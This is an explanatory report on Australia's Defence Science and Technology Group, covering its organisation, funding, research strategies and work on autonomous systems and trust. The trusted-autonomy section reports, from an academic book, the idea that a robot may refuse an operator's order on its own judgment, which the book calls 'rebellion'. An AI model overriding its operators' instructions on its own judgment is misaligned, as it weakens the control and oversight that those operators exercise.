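# Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group and its research on AI and autonomy

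## Origins, the 2015 renaming and the present divisions

The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence. It has its own laboratories, scientists and engineers, and advises the department and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), which comprises the navy, army and air force, on technology. From 1974 until 30 June 2015 it was called the Defence Science and Technology Organisation (DSTO). It is led by the Chief Defence Scientist, Professor Tanya Monro, who took the post in March 2019 and still held it in August 2026 (Department of Defence, 2026).

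The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which examines how federal bodies manage public money, lists four core roles for DSTG: supporting ADF operations, helping to maintain and improve equipment already in service, helping Defence to be a "smart buyer" of new equipment, and doing research for the ADF's future needs. Only the last role closely resembles the work of a university laboratory. According to a definition quoted by the Parliament of Australia, a smart buyer keeps enough technical knowledge among its own staff to specify what it needs and judge what a contractor delivers.

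Because the organisation is in-house, its scientists also work close to the people who use the equipment. Admiral Mark Hammond, the ADF's chief, recalled at the August 2026 press conference that on his first trip to sea in an Australian submarine, one of the organisation's scientists was aboard running experiments.

DSTG is easy to confuse with the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation (CSIRO), Australia's national civilian science agency. CSIRO is larger and works for industry and the public, whereas DSTG works mainly for the Department of Defence and under its secrecy rules.

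The government set up the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA) in July 2023 to move new technology into military use quickly. Unlike DSTG, which has laboratories and a permanent scientific staff, ASCA has programs and a contracting budget, and it works largely by paying companies and universities. By May 2026 it had signed more than 130 contracts worth over $409 million (Australian dollars, as throughout), according to the Department of Defence's *Defence Industry Development Strategy* (2026).

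ASCA began under the Chief Defence Scientist and was still there in June 2024, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Institutional Context* (2024). By the time the defence trade publication EX2 covered the reforms that the government announced in December 2025, ASCA had moved to the Vice Chief of the Defence Force, the ADF's second in command. The department now treats ASCA and DSTG as separate ways of turning ideas into equipment.

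One link between them is the Emerging and Disruptive Technologies program, the most research-minded of ASCA's three. It pays for projects that typically last three to five years, and nobody expects it to produce a purchase in the short term. Each year ASCA announces the program's priorities in statements that the Chief Defence Scientist endorses, according to the undated Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* page. DSTG's head therefore has a say in the subjects, while the contracts are ASCA's. (The page may describe the arrangement as it stood before ASCA moved.)

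### The laboratories that became DSTO

Australian defence science goes back to 1907. By 1910 chemists were studying explosives in a guardhouse at Victoria Barracks in Melbourne, and for the next few decades the work stayed close to the munitions factories.

Aircraft research followed in 1939, when CSIRO's forerunner, a civilian agency, opened an aeronautical laboratory at Fishermans Bend in Melbourne. David Warren invented the "black box" flight recorder there in the 1950s, after the government had transferred the laboratory to the Department of Supply and Development in 1949. Civilian and military science in Australia were not clearly separated at first, and one of DSTG's two largest sites began as a civilian laboratory.

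The other large site, at Salisbury on the northern edge of Adelaide, dates from 1947. It supported a joint project that Britain and Australia had begun the year before to test guided weapons at Woomera, in the South Australian desert. In 1955 the Salisbury establishment merged with the neighbouring laboratories to form the Weapons Research Establishment, whose staff built and launched Australia's first satellite in 1967. The site is now called Edinburgh. Most of DSTG's staff still work in South Australia and Victoria, with 51 per cent and 30 per cent of the workforce respectively, according to DSTG's 2024 account. Only 9 per cent are in Canberra, where the headquarters are.

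In 1974 the government formed DSTO by merging the Australian Defence Scientific Service, which had included most of these laboratories since 1949, with the armed services' own research units and the Science Branch of the Department of Defence. The merger moved many of the scientists from departments concerned with supply and manufacturing to Defence, the department that would use their results.

After the merger, DSTO kept its laboratories separate, and in 1978 it split the Weapons Research Establishment into four. Mergers in 1994 reduced the number of laboratories to two. A reorganisation in 2002 increased it to three, named Platforms Sciences, Systems Sciences and Information Sciences. Two of those names are used again in the present structure.

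### The First Principles Review and the new name

The name changed because of a review of the whole Department of Defence. In August 2014 the Minister for Defence appointed a team of five, led by the businessman David Peever, to work out how the department should be organised. Shortly before, the National Commission of Audit, which the government had set up in October 2013 to look for savings, had proposed that ministers assess DSTO for outsourcing.

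Peever's team published its report, the Department of Defence's *First Principles Review* (2015), in April 2015. The team concluded that Defence behaved like a federation, in which each part ran its own processes and resisted the centre. It recommended a model called "One Defence", with a stronger centre that sets direction and tests proposals, a single process that follows equipment from first idea to disposal, shared support services, and department-wide workforce planning.

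The team sided with DSTO on outsourcing. It saw "no clear case" for the idea and thought it might harm the support that Defence received. But the team wrote that DSTO "struggled to articulate clearly" what it contributed, and wanted examples and figures showing its value. It also found DSTO top-heavy, recommended disbanding its advisory board, and asked for stronger ties with universities and a review of research priorities.

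Recommendation 2.17 would have changed DSTO most, by moving it into the new Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group, the part of Defence that buys and maintains equipment. "Capability" is Defence's word for equipment together with the people, training and support that make it useful. The two-sentence argument for the move was that about 80 per cent of DSTO's work supported capability projects, so DSTO was largely an enabler of them and belonged with the group that delivered them.

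The 80 per cent figure shows where most of the effort went, but it is weaker evidence of where the scientists should report. Inside the acquisition group, they would have assessed the technical risks of projects their own superiors were responsible for, and the other 20 per cent of their work would have had to compete with delivery schedules for attention.

The government declined "at this time" to move DSTG into the acquisition group. According to both the Parliament of Australia and ANAO, it agreed, at least in principle, to the other 75 of the review's 76 recommendations (six key and 70 specific). The minister undertook to reconsider the move in the yearly updates on implementation. That left enough doubt for a parliamentary committee to recommend that the government make clear that DSTG would not join the acquisition group. The same committee wanted DSTG to keep to its areas of competence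 and away from technical risk assessments. It is odd to want both, since those assessments are one of the better reasons for keeping DSTG separate.

The new name took effect on 1 July 2015. Richardson and Binskin (2015), the department's two heads, listed it with other changes in a circular, *Organisational Shifts and Name Changes in Defence from 01 July 2015*. On the same day the Defence Materiel Organisation, the old purchasing body, became the Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group, and the Defence Support and Reform Group became the Estate and Infrastructure Group. "Group" is the department's usual word for one of its major parts, whereas "Organisation" had suggested a partly separate body.

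The Defence Science and Technology Group's website notice, *Stop Press! Name Change* (2015), told people who dealt with DSTO that contracts, working arrangements and points of contact would stay the same. DSTG made a more substantial change in 2015 when it abolished its advisory board, as the review had recommended. It then adopted the department's general probity rules for its dealings with outside partners.

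### What the auditors found

During the 2015–16 financial year, ANAO examined how effectively DSTG administered its science and technology work for Defence. ANAO staff read records and interviewed managers and scientists at the headquarters and the two main sites. They did not examine DSTG's Strategic Research Investment program or its work for other national security agencies, so the findings concern the more immediate services to Defence and cover little long-range research.

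DSTG issued a new strategic plan in April 2013 and then restructured. It had concluded that too little of its work addressed Defence's longer-term needs, that it could not easily build up a new field or drop an old one, and that its dealings with outsiders were too transactional. The auditors approved of the general direction of these changes.

DSTG knew it had difficulty showing in numbers how far its work matched Defence's priorities. Its management information system recorded what each client wanted, the tasks that followed and the items due for delivery. ANAO thought the design sound, but staff used the system mostly to track individual pieces of work and seldom to connect them to a larger goal. DSTG also had no common way of managing its work. Each scientific area had its own process, so senior managers could not be sure that anybody was checking progress against milestones. In surveys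 in 2013 and 2014, clients were generally satisfied with DSTG but complained about progress reports, project management and the time that work took.

DSTG preferred to describe its value by results, such as lives and money saved. It had hired the consultancy ACIL Allen to value ten projects, and ACIL Allen put their benefit to Australia at $5.1 billion. This partly meets the request from Peever's team for "actual amounts", but because the ten projects were selected, the figure doesn't show what a typical project is worth. ANAO suggested that DSTG also report internally on whether work was delivered on time and within the expected cost.

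The audit made one recommendation, that DSTG set minimum requirements for recording key information, monitoring progress, and using the system's data in performance reports. Defence agreed and said it had already assigned staff and money to improve project management and the information system.

### The nine divisions

The Chief Defence Scientist answers to the Minister for Defence through the Secretary, the department's top civil servant. The office also has to respond to the priorities of the Secretary, the chief of the ADF, the heads of the three services and the leaders of the department's other groups, according to the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Our leadership* page. Monro came to the job from the University of South Australia, where she led research and innovation, according to Pyne Online's *Appointment of Chief Defence Scientist* (2019), a release from the defence minister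 at the time.

The divisions below her are of three kinds, which the Defence Science and Technology Group's *Our structure* page calls program delivery, capability development and enabling. Each program delivery division looks after the science for some part of the military, its customer. Capability development divisions hold the scientific disciplines and develop DSTG's own expertise. Enabling divisions supply technical services, planning and outside relations. In 2024, DSTG counted three program delivery divisions, four capability development divisions and two enabling divisions. The table sorts the nine by the remits on DSTG's *Our divisions* page, which gives the same count.

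| Division | Kind | Remit |
|---|---|---|
| Air & Maritime | Program delivery | Programs for the air and maritime domains |
| Land and Integrated Force | Program delivery | Programs for land forces and for the services acting together |
| Space, Intelligence, National Security and Cyber | Program delivery | Programs for defence intelligence and joint operations |
| Information Sciences | Capability development | Computational science, autonomy, cyber, communications and computing |
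| Platforms | Capability development | Vehicles, ships and aircraft, including robotics and autonomous systems; materials |
| Human and Decision Sciences | Capability development | Decision-making and the effectiveness of people in complex operations |
| Sensors & Effectors | Capability development | Surveillance sensors, electronic warfare, weapons; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear research |
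| Research Technology and Operations | Enabling | Specialist technical and business services |
| Science Strategic Planning and Engagement | Enabling | Strategy, policy and relations with outside partners |

The two enabling divisions may have changed since then. DSTG's leadership page lists the same seven research divisions, but it lists a "DSTG Headquarters" instead of the other two.

Information Sciences lists autonomy in its remit, and Platforms covers robotics and autonomous systems. Human and Decision Sciences does the research on decisions. None of the nine descriptions mentions AI. Information Sciences is the natural place to look for it because its remit includes computing, but any of the research divisions might use AI as a method.

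This arrangement is fairly new. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *DST Organisation Structure* (2016) shows most research divisions organised by branch of warfare, such as Land, Maritime, Aerospace, and Cyber and Electronic Warfare. New divisions for Information Sciences, Platforms, and Human and Decision Sciences appear in a later chart, dated March 2023 (Defence Science and Technology Group, 2023). A specialist in autonomy no longer has to belong to a division that works for the navy or the army, but any sizeable project now involves several divisions.

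Suppose the navy wants small uncrewed boats to search the approach to a harbour for mines. Air & Maritime would own the program and agree with the navy on what counts as success. Platforms would work on the hull and on controlling the boat in a swell. Sensors & Effectors would work on the sonar, and Information Sciences on the software that chooses where to search next when the radio link drops out. Human and Decision Sciences would test sailors in a simulator to find out how many boats one person can supervise before missing a mistake. Research Technology and Operations might help with the trials, and Science Strategic Planning and Engagement might bring in a university. The navy could receive a prototype or, equally, advice that a boat already on the market will do.

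### Staff and money

Published totals for DSTG's staff differ, even within one document. The text of the 2024 account gives "over 2,200 staff and contractors", but its charts for April 2024 add up to about 2,450 people, of whom 84 per cent work in science and technology. Other published totals exceed 2,500.

Staff surveys provide a check on DSTG's headcount. The Defence Science and Technology Group's *Cygnet Award Application #4* (2026), part of a scheme for gender equity in science, reports 1,198 replies to a 2025 survey, a response rate of 51 per cent, which implies about 2,350 staff. The same calculation for the 2021 survey gives about 2,460, and ANAO's figure for 2015–16 was 2,300. DSTG is therefore about as large as it was a decade ago, though it may have shrunk a little since 2021. It makes up roughly 12 per cent of the 20,169 civilian staff planned for 2026–27 in the Department of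 Defence's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026).

DSTG's budget was $432 million in 2015–16, or 1.4 per cent of Defence's total. A later figure of $633 million appears to come from the 2023–24 budget papers. Defence expects $59.5 billion from the government in 2026–27, so if DSTG's budget has stayed near $633 million, its share is now about 1 per cent.

### The 2026 reforms

On 1 July 2026 the government merged three Defence groups, the Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group and those for naval shipbuilding and guided weapons, into a new Defence Delivery Group. The new group is to become an agency with its own budget a year later. DSTG was not part of the merger and stays where it was. The 2015 refusal looks more important in hindsight, because if DSTO had joined the acquisition group, its scientists would presumably now be leaving the department with the acquisition staff.

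The reforms do affect the Chief Defence Scientist's standing. In May 2026, the glossary in the Department of Defence's *Portfolio Budget Statements 2026-27* (2026) still listed the office among the "Capability Managers", the officials responsible for building up and sustaining particular capabilities. The Department of Defence's *Rebuilding Defence Capability* (2026) ends the Capability Manager role. Instead, the Vice Chief of the Defence Force sponsors new projects in all five warfighting domains (maritime, land, air, space and cyber), and lead delivery agencies carry them out. The new delivery agency leads on warfighting equipment, and two existing groups lead on computing and on buildings. DSTG is neither a sponsor nor a lead delivery agency.

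Under the plan, the new system is meant to bring in scientific advice early, while requirements are still taking shape. Every project must now also consider a product that is already on the market, and a sponsor who wants something more has to justify it. This rule gives DSTG more work as a smart buyer, because somebody has to judge whether the existing product is good enough. It probably also makes it harder for inventions from DSTG's own laboratories to reach the ADF.

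## Research strategies and university partnerships from 2016 to 2026

Since 2016 the Department of Defence has issued four lists of research priorities. The first came with a fund and the other three with strategies. Over the decade the lists became shorter and focused more on particular weapons and machines.

The government announced the Next Generation Technologies Fund in its 2016 Defence White Paper and launched it in March 2017 to pay for research that might lead to new military equipment years later. DSTG ran it. The fund was worth around $730 million over the decade to mid-2026, according to the Department of Defence's *A New Approach to Defence Innovation*. A companion program, the Defence Innovation Hub, had around $640 million to develop more mature ideas with industry.

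The Department of Defence's launch release, *$730 Million fund for game-changing defence technologies* (2017), lists trusted autonomous systems among the fund's nine priorities, alongside cyber security, space and quantum technologies. These systems are machines that choose their own actions and that people have good reason to rely on. The Minister for Defence Industry's *Australian Universities receive $5.7 million to develop game changing defence capabilities* (2017) reports that 22 universities shared the first grants in May 2017, with $2 million of the $5.7 million going to trusted autonomous systems. Materials science received the next largest amount, $960,000.

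Four years after the launch, the Department of Defence reported that the fund had invested over $164 million in more than 275 projects. That was less than a quarter of the planned total and averaged about $600,000 a project. In 2023, before the fund's planned decade was over, the government replaced both it and the Defence Innovation Hub with ASCA, as Defence Connect's *Government launches $3.4bn defence tech overhaul* reported.

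### "More, together" and the STaR Shots

While the fund was still running, the Department of Defence (2020) published *More, together*, a science strategy to 2030. *More, together* concluded that Australia produces knowledge well but uses it poorly. In international rankings from 2016, Australia came third of 36 countries for researchers in government and higher education per thousand people employed and eighth of 36 for highly cited publications, but 27th of 38 for the share of publications with an author from industry. These figures cover Australian research as a whole, so they don't show why any particular defence idea stalls.

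The department complained that universities tended to join its projects at the start and companies only later, so an idea could be lost in the handover from one to the other. It wanted all the partners to work together from the beginning on "a smaller number of bigger research goals".

The strategy had three supporting pillars:

- **One Defence S&T capability** ("S&T" is science and technology) put the Chief Defence Scientist in charge of planning and obtaining research for the whole department.
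- **Brilliant people, collaborative culture** covered recruitment, training and movement of staff between Defence, universities and industry.
- **Outstanding research infrastructure powering innovation** covered laboratories and test sites that Defence could share with its partners.

The department set measures of success for each pillar, but no numerical targets. One measure is "increased use of collaborative agreements", which almost any increase would satisfy.

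The main new idea was the Science, Technology and Research (STaR) Shot, a large research program aimed at one hard military problem. Each STaR Shot needed a sponsor of three-star rank (a vice admiral, lieutenant general or air marshal), so that a senior ADF officer wanted the result. A DSTG division chief and a program leader were responsible for the science. They were to design the work with universities and companies, build and test prototypes, and demonstrate a new capability within ten years, with a plan for bringing it into service.

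The model was the Jindalee Operational Radar Network (JORN), an over-the-horizon radar that reflects radio waves off the upper atmosphere to detect aircraft and ships far beyond the range of ordinary radar. JORN is a better model for the ambition than for the timetable, because the department's chronology dates it from 1972 and describes it as the product of basic research that matured gradually.

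The table lists all eight STaR Shots. Its last column draws on the research opportunities in the Department of Defence's *Science Technology and Research (STaR) Shots* (2020), some of which the department revised in March 2022.

| STaR Shot | Problem | Where AI or autonomy appears |
|---|---|---|
| Agile command and control | Directing forces faster across all domains | AI, autonomy and human-machine teams to assist decisions |
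| Information warfare | Combining cyber, electronic and influence operations | AI and machine learning for speed and scale |
| Disruptive weapon effects | New weapons for heavily defended areas | Weapons that swarm or work as a team |
| Remote undersea surveillance | Watching the seas around Australia for submarines and other threats | Autonomous vehicles; software that detects and tracks without supervision |
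| Resilient multi-mission space | Satellite services that survive attack | Satellites that reconfigure themselves |
| Battle-ready platforms | Keeping ships, aircraft and vehicles available | AI to assess their condition and plan upkeep |
| Quantum-assured position, navigation and timing | Working without satellite navigation | Not mentioned |
| Operating in CBRN environments | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Not mentioned |

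AI and autonomy appear in six of the eight STaR Shots, but none was named for either. This may be because the department wanted to define each military problem without prescribing the solution, although one title does include "quantum". Trusted autonomous systems, a named priority in 2016, had no STaR Shot of its own. It remained on the fund's list, and the department still called the fund its main vehicle for critical technologies.

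The first eight STaR Shots were due to demonstrate results by about 2030. In the 2024 strategy, the department described results from two of them. The command and control program had produced PHOEBE, a prototype for planning operations. The quantum program had developed portable atomic clocks from technology created at the University of Adelaide and tested them aboard a New Zealand navy ship during the 2022 Rim of the Pacific exercise.

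The clocks matter because satellite navigation signals also supply precise time, and an enemy can jam those signals. Ordinary commercial clocks perform poorly on a rolling ship, but the department reported no such trouble with the clocks it tested. Defence laboratories in the United States and Britain took part in joint testing. This is solid progress on timing, though a ship with a perfect clock still needs another way to find its position. The department did not describe results from the other six programs. Some of that work may be secret, so the lack of published results is weak evidence that the programs failed.

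### The 2024 strategy

The Department of Defence published the next strategy, *Accelerating Asymmetric Advantage*, in September 2024. By then the government had concluded that Australia could no longer count on ten years' warning of a major conflict, and had adopted a "strategy of denial", which means deterring an adversary from projecting force against Australia. An "asymmetric" advantage uses a strength against an opponent's weakness, so that countering it costs the opponent far more than it cost Australia.

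The strategy has six priorities:

- hypersonics, for striking at long range (hypersonic weapons travel at more than five times the speed of sound);
- directed energy, such as lasers and microwaves used as weapons;
- trusted autonomy;
- quantum technology;
- information warfare;
- long-range fires, meaning precision missiles launched from land.

These six priorities came from the government's 2024 National Defence Strategy and its investment program, not from DSTG itself. In 2023, Defence Connect had already listed the same six as priorities for ASCA.

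The work has four "lines of effort". "Anticipating the future" means looking for technologies that might help or threaten the ADF. "Experimentation" means using wargames, simulations and trials to find where research would make the most difference, then improving prototypes in repeated rounds. "Integrated ecosystem" covers partnerships, including classified briefings so that outside researchers know what problem they are meant to solve. "Mission driven" means fitting each program's size and length to the problem.

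The loss of warning time made ten-year research programs harder to justify. The department responded by dividing the work into shorter and longer programs. ASCA's missions would typically take no more than three years, while a revised program called STaR Shot 2.0 would keep the ten-year horizon. Each new STaR Shot would have specific goals, and military users would help design it from the outset. STaR Shot 2.0 also combined early exploration, university networks and new research centres in one program. The department did not name any of the new STaR Shots in the strategy, so it is hard to tell which of the original eight survived. It said that it should be prepared to stop work unlikely to meet the ADF's objectives.

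### The 2026 strategy

The department had promised to update the strategy every two years, and it launched the next version on 4 August 2026. The Department of Defence's *Launch of the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) calls it a ten-year blueprint. Its six priorities are long-range fires and hypersonic weapons, high-energy lasers, autonomous systems, quantum technology, AI, and undersea warfare. According to the Department of Defence's *2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), these priorities again come from the government's wider plan, this time the 2026 National Defence Strategy.

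At the launch, Monro called the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution". Asked what had changed since 2024, Hammond first cited Ukraine's drone attack on Russia's strategic bombers. According to the Department of Defence's transcript, he said about 117 drones, worth roughly $1,000 each, had done about $7 billion of damage. He also mentioned uncrewed vessels in the waters off Ukraine and hypersonic missile tests in Australia's region.

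Page (2026) argues in *Australia puts speed ahead of perfection in new defence technology strategy* that the larger change was in how Defence would buy equipment. The strategy lets Defence accept the "lowest acceptable level" of an effect if the equipment arrives within the required time. For example, if the navy needs an underwater vehicle to patrol for at least ten days, one that can do so next year could be preferable to one that manages thirty days but arrives in 2033. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and for an autonomous vehicle that decision has to cover reliability as well as endurance.

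This approach is a marked departure from traditional procurement, as Page said, but it predates 2026. The Department of Defence adopted "minimum viable capability" in its 2024 strategy and defined it in almost the same words.

### Four lists compared

The 2016 list names fields of technology for one research fund, the 2020 list names military problems, and the 2024 and 2026 lists set priorities for innovation across the whole department. The table groups their entries by subject, and a dash means that the list has no separate heading for that subject.

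| Subject | 2016 fund | 2020 STaR Shots | 2024 strategy | 2026 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Trusted autonomous systems | – | Trusted autonomy | Autonomous systems |
| AI | – | – | – | Artificial intelligence |
| Quantum | Quantum technologies | Quantum-assured position, navigation and timing | Quantum technology | Quantum technology |
| Weapons | Advanced sensors, hypersonics and directed energy | Disruptive weapon effects | Hypersonics; directed energy; long-range fires | Long-range fires and hypersonic weapons; high-energy lasers |
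| Undersea | – | Remote undersea surveillance | – | Undersea warfare |
| Cyber and information | Cyber | Information warfare | Information warfare | – |
| Space | Space capabilities | Resilient multi-mission space | – | – |
| Intelligence and surveillance | Integrated intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | – | – | – |
| Command and control | – | Agile command and control | – | – |
| Materials and upkeep | Multidisciplinary material sciences | Battle-ready platforms | – | – |
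| Health and hazards | Medical countermeasures | Operating in CBRN environments | – | – |
| Human performance | Enhanced human performance | – | – | – |

A dash doesn't mean that research stopped. In 2020 the department said that many programs, including medical countermeasures, would continue alongside the STaR Shots.

AI was already part of a Defence priority in 2024, when the department defined trusted autonomy as secure and resilient capabilities "enabled by artificial intelligence and machine learning models". EX2's *Defence launches the 2026 Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) describes AI and undersea warfare as "all-new priorities", but only the headings were new.

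AI was also among the priorities that Australia shares with the United States and Britain under AUKUS Pillar II, the part of their defence partnership that covers advanced technologies. The Department of Defence's *Defence Innovation, Science and Technology Strategy* (2024), a one-page summary, lists these alongside Australia's own six priorities. The shared priorities include "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" and "Undersea Capabilities". Listing these priorities is weaker evidence of actual research than the definition of trusted autonomy. Page reported that Kurt Campbell, a former US deputy secretary of state, said countries had done most of the relevant work individually.

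The separate heading may still make a difference. In 2024 the department tied trusted autonomy partly to tracking and intercepting targets, a description that fits a drone better than software for reading satellite images. At the 2026 launch, Monro said that AI was most useful where people must decide quickly and have too much information to process. Research on such uses doesn't require a robot, and it now has its own priority. The autonomy heading no longer includes the word "trusted", which could reflect a change of emphasis or simply a shorter name.

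### How universities take part

DSTG invites proposals from universities that have signed its Defence Science Partnering agreement. In a 2021 call for work on operations research, the mathematical study of how best to use forces and equipment, universities had from 1 to 26 March to submit proposals (Defence Innovation Network, 2021). DSTG would notify the chosen partners from 7 April, and the two sides had until 2 July to settle the work and the contracts. The research would last a year. Nearly three months is a long time to negotiate a one-year project. In 2024 the department undertook to speed up the agreement process and to let companies and several other partners join.

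In 2020 the Department of Defence said it expected universities to join the Defence Industry Security Program and to have accredited facilities and researchers with security clearances. These measures protect the work, but presumably also favour universities that can afford the facilities and have staff who can obtain clearance.

Through AUSMURI, a grant scheme within the Next Generation Technologies Fund, Australian universities could join teams in a US defence research program. Australia's Department of Defence chose from the American topics and offered up to $1 million a year for three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to its *AUSMURI 2022 Opportunity Announced*. One of the 2022 topics was error correction for quantum computers.

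Some research networks bring several universities together on one subject. The Human Performance Research network, set up in 2016, studies the physical and mental performance of military personnel. DSTG has also sought universities for a network on energetic materials (explosives and propellants) that would do research and train future staff, according to the Department of Defence's *Call for Expressions of Interest*. Others are regional. In September 2026 the Queensland University of Technology became the seventh partner in an alliance covering Queensland and the Northern Territory, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *QUT joins Queensland Defence Science Alliance* (2026).

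The 2024 strategy also provides for university chairs, whose holders are to promote and build up research in a subject. The department did not say how many chairs it wanted or who would pay for them.

Defence Research Centres are the most ambitious of these arrangements. Each is to work on a long-term theme in a secure environment, with staff from Defence, universities and industry. Its headquarters are on one university campus, but other parts of the centre can be elsewhere. Each centre runs for five years, with a full review in the fourth year to decide whether it should continue. Defence chooses partners by competition and expects them to share the cost. It also wants each centre to look for civilian uses of its work, which could help fund the centre.

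DSTG had tried something similar for the STaR Shot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The Department of Defence invited universities to form a centre formally led by one university, but it preferred a consortium of near-equal partners with industry involved.

The department announced the first Defence Research Centre on 3 August 2026, nearly two years after the 2024 strategy introduced the model. The centre's theme is Operational Energy Transitions, and it is to develop resilient, portable and scalable energy supplies for military forces. The Department of Defence (2026) called it a "significant investment" but did not publish a sum. It did not name a host either, because the competition for a lead partner was about to begin. DSTG was due to brief possible bidders on the role's requirements on 1 October, according to the Department of Defence's *Operational Energy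 Transitions Defence Research Centre Industry Briefing* (2026).

The department described this centre as the first of two planned for 2025–26, a financial year that had ended a month before the announcement. Its theme, energy, is also a little surprising, because it was not among the six priorities of 2024 or the six that the government launched the day after the announcement.

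## Research on autonomous systems and trust in them

A small four-wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner can be remotely controlled, automated or autonomous. Under remote control, a person watches the camera picture and steers. An automated robot follows rules fixed in advance for conditions its designers foresaw, such as following a painted line around a warehouse every night and stopping when something touches its bumper. With autonomy, a person gives the robot a goal, such as mapping an unfamiliar building, and the robot chooses where to go, even when a door on its planned route turns out to be locked.

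Uncertainty distinguishes autonomy from automation. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) explain in their introduction to *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, a book they edited, that fairly simple automation is enough in a predictable setting. Scholz and Reid worked at DSTG, and Abbass at the University of New South Wales.

A robot's autonomy also depends partly on how people are using it, which can change within minutes. Olson, Strom and colleagues built a system, described in *Progress towards multi-robot reconnaissance and the MAGIC 2010 Competition*, in which operators could steer a robot directly, choose a destination and let the robot find the path, or leave the choice of task to the software.

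### Two meanings of trusted autonomy

Abbass and colleagues describe an autonomous agent by its intent, awareness and capability. The agent compares its perception of the world with its goal state, then acts to reduce the difference. It must also withstand the effects of its environment. The ideal is a machine that cooperates with people and other machines while it can, and works independently when communications fail.

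In their account, people have to decide whether to trust the machine, and a sufficiently autonomous machine has to decide whether to trust people. For example, an operator might send a robot down a corridor where another robot has just found a bomb. A robot that obeys every order would be destroyed, but one that weighs the order against what it knows might refuse. One chapter of the book discusses such refusals, including refusal of an illegal order, under the name "rebellion".

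In another chapter, Bringsjord and Naveen give a formal proof that an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy in the eyes of a fully informed, rational observer. The proof depends on their definitions of those terms. They conclude that engineers have to build in legal and ethical limits, because autonomy alone will not produce good behaviour.

The Department of Defence's 2024 strategy used "trusted autonomy" more narrowly, for a combination of tracking and intercepting targets with "rapid, supervised decision-making". This describes equipment that the department wants, with a person in charge of it, and leaves out the machine's trust in people. The strategy also doesn't define "supervised". An operator might have to approve every interception, or might only watch and be able to stop one, which may be the only practical option against a fast missile.

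### Reliability and trust

Reliability is how consistently a system does its job under given conditions. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the system. In the DSTG report *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) divide trust into competence and integrity. A machine has no motives or honesty of its own, so its integrity has to come from the people who build and run it. Someone can therefore follow directions from Google Maps while distrusting what Google does with the data.

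The report includes a case in which people did not rely on correct information. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's computer had recorded the aircraft's civilian signal, and another ship confirmed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. Distrust of the computer may not have been the reason, since the crew were under attack from speedboats and their commander expected an air attack as well.

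The Boeing 737 Max is an example of the opposite error. Operators and testing authorities accepted the aircraft without knowing enough about its automation, and its automatic flight-control system, MCAS, contributed to crashes that killed hundreds of people.

Devitt and colleagues warn that people usually learn about a new system by watching it work, which teaches them little about where it will fail. One proposed remedy is for the system to report its confidence, but a figure of 65 per cent is of little use unless the operator knows what it measures. An image classifier trained only on tanks and trucks may label a school bus a truck with high confidence, because it divides its probability between those two classes. It needs a separate way to detect objects outside its training data.

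### The MAGIC contest

In 2010 nearly all military robots in service were remotely controlled, typically by at least one operator each. DSTO and the US Army's Research, Development and Engineering Command wanted one person to be able to manage several. They organised and paid for the Multi-Autonomous Ground-robotic International Challenge (MAGIC), in which outside teams built the robots. *DSTO & R&D* (Butler, 2010), an article by a DSTO staff member, reports 23 entries from seven countries. Three teams from the United States, one from Turkey and one from Australia reached the final at the Adelaide Showgrounds that November.

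Each team had three and a half hours to map an area 500 metres square, indoors and outdoors, and to deal with simulated bombs and hostile people, using at least three robots. Nobody could touch the robots, but two operators could intervene from a control station. The organisers timed these interventions and deducted points for them.

A robot that came within 2.5 metres of a bomb set it off, and a team that lost a civilian forfeited all its points for that phase. To neutralise a bomb, a team had to send a second type of robot to shine a laser pointer on it for 15 seconds. To neutralise a hostile person, a team had to keep the person in sight of two robots for 30 seconds. These rules tested cooperation between robots more than each robot's skill.

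Team Michigan won the US$750,000 first prize with 14 robots, twice as many as the next largest team had. Each robot had a plywood body and lawnmower wheels, and cost US$11,500. In the first two phases the team neutralised 10 of the 12 fixed bombs and both moving hostile people. In the third phase, a hostile person patrolling near a civilian blocked the way in, and the team ran out of time.

Ferguson (2011), in *Defence Business*, reports that the Australian team, MAGICian, came fifth, but *Exploration and Mapping with Autonomous Robot Teams*, a later article about the winning system, puts it fourth.

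Michigan's robots found safe paths and detected dangerous objects by themselves, and a central computer could assign their tasks. The operators' hardest job was keeping the shared map correct. A robot stuck on a kerb with its wheels spinning may calculate that it has moved several metres, and that error can distort the map for the whole team. Early in the first phase, one robot's position error forced the operators to pause all 14 robots.

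The team had not recorded how often its operator corrected the map, so Olson and colleagues later replayed the data from the second phase while the operator re-enacted his work. He made 175 corrections, about one every 24 seconds, though he once went more than five minutes without touching the system. These figures are rough estimates because the replay was less stressful than the contest and left out the second operator's work.

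Two people ran 14 robots, a large improvement on one operator per robot, but both were busy. Much of the gain seems to have come from showing all the robots on a single map. With an earlier version that showed a separate map for each robot, operators could not handle more than five or six.

### Allied trials and the Trusted Autonomous Systems centre

The next step was to make machines from different countries work together. In November 2018 the Australian navy and DSTG hosted Autonomous Warrior at Jervis Bay, on the east coast. Researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States connected air, land and sea vehicles to a shared control system, so that one group of operators could direct them all.

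The AUKUS partners held their first trial of AI and autonomy at Upavon, in southern England, in April 2023. Drones and ground vehicles searched together for military targets. The teams retrained their target-recognition models during flights and exchanged models between the three countries' systems. Later that year, in South Australia, the partners subjected robotic vehicles to jamming and laser attack to test whether the vehicles could keep operating. In a 2024 trial in Britain, they used AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and responding to it. The public announcements contained little about error rates, so they are better evidence that the systems could work together than that they were trustworthy.

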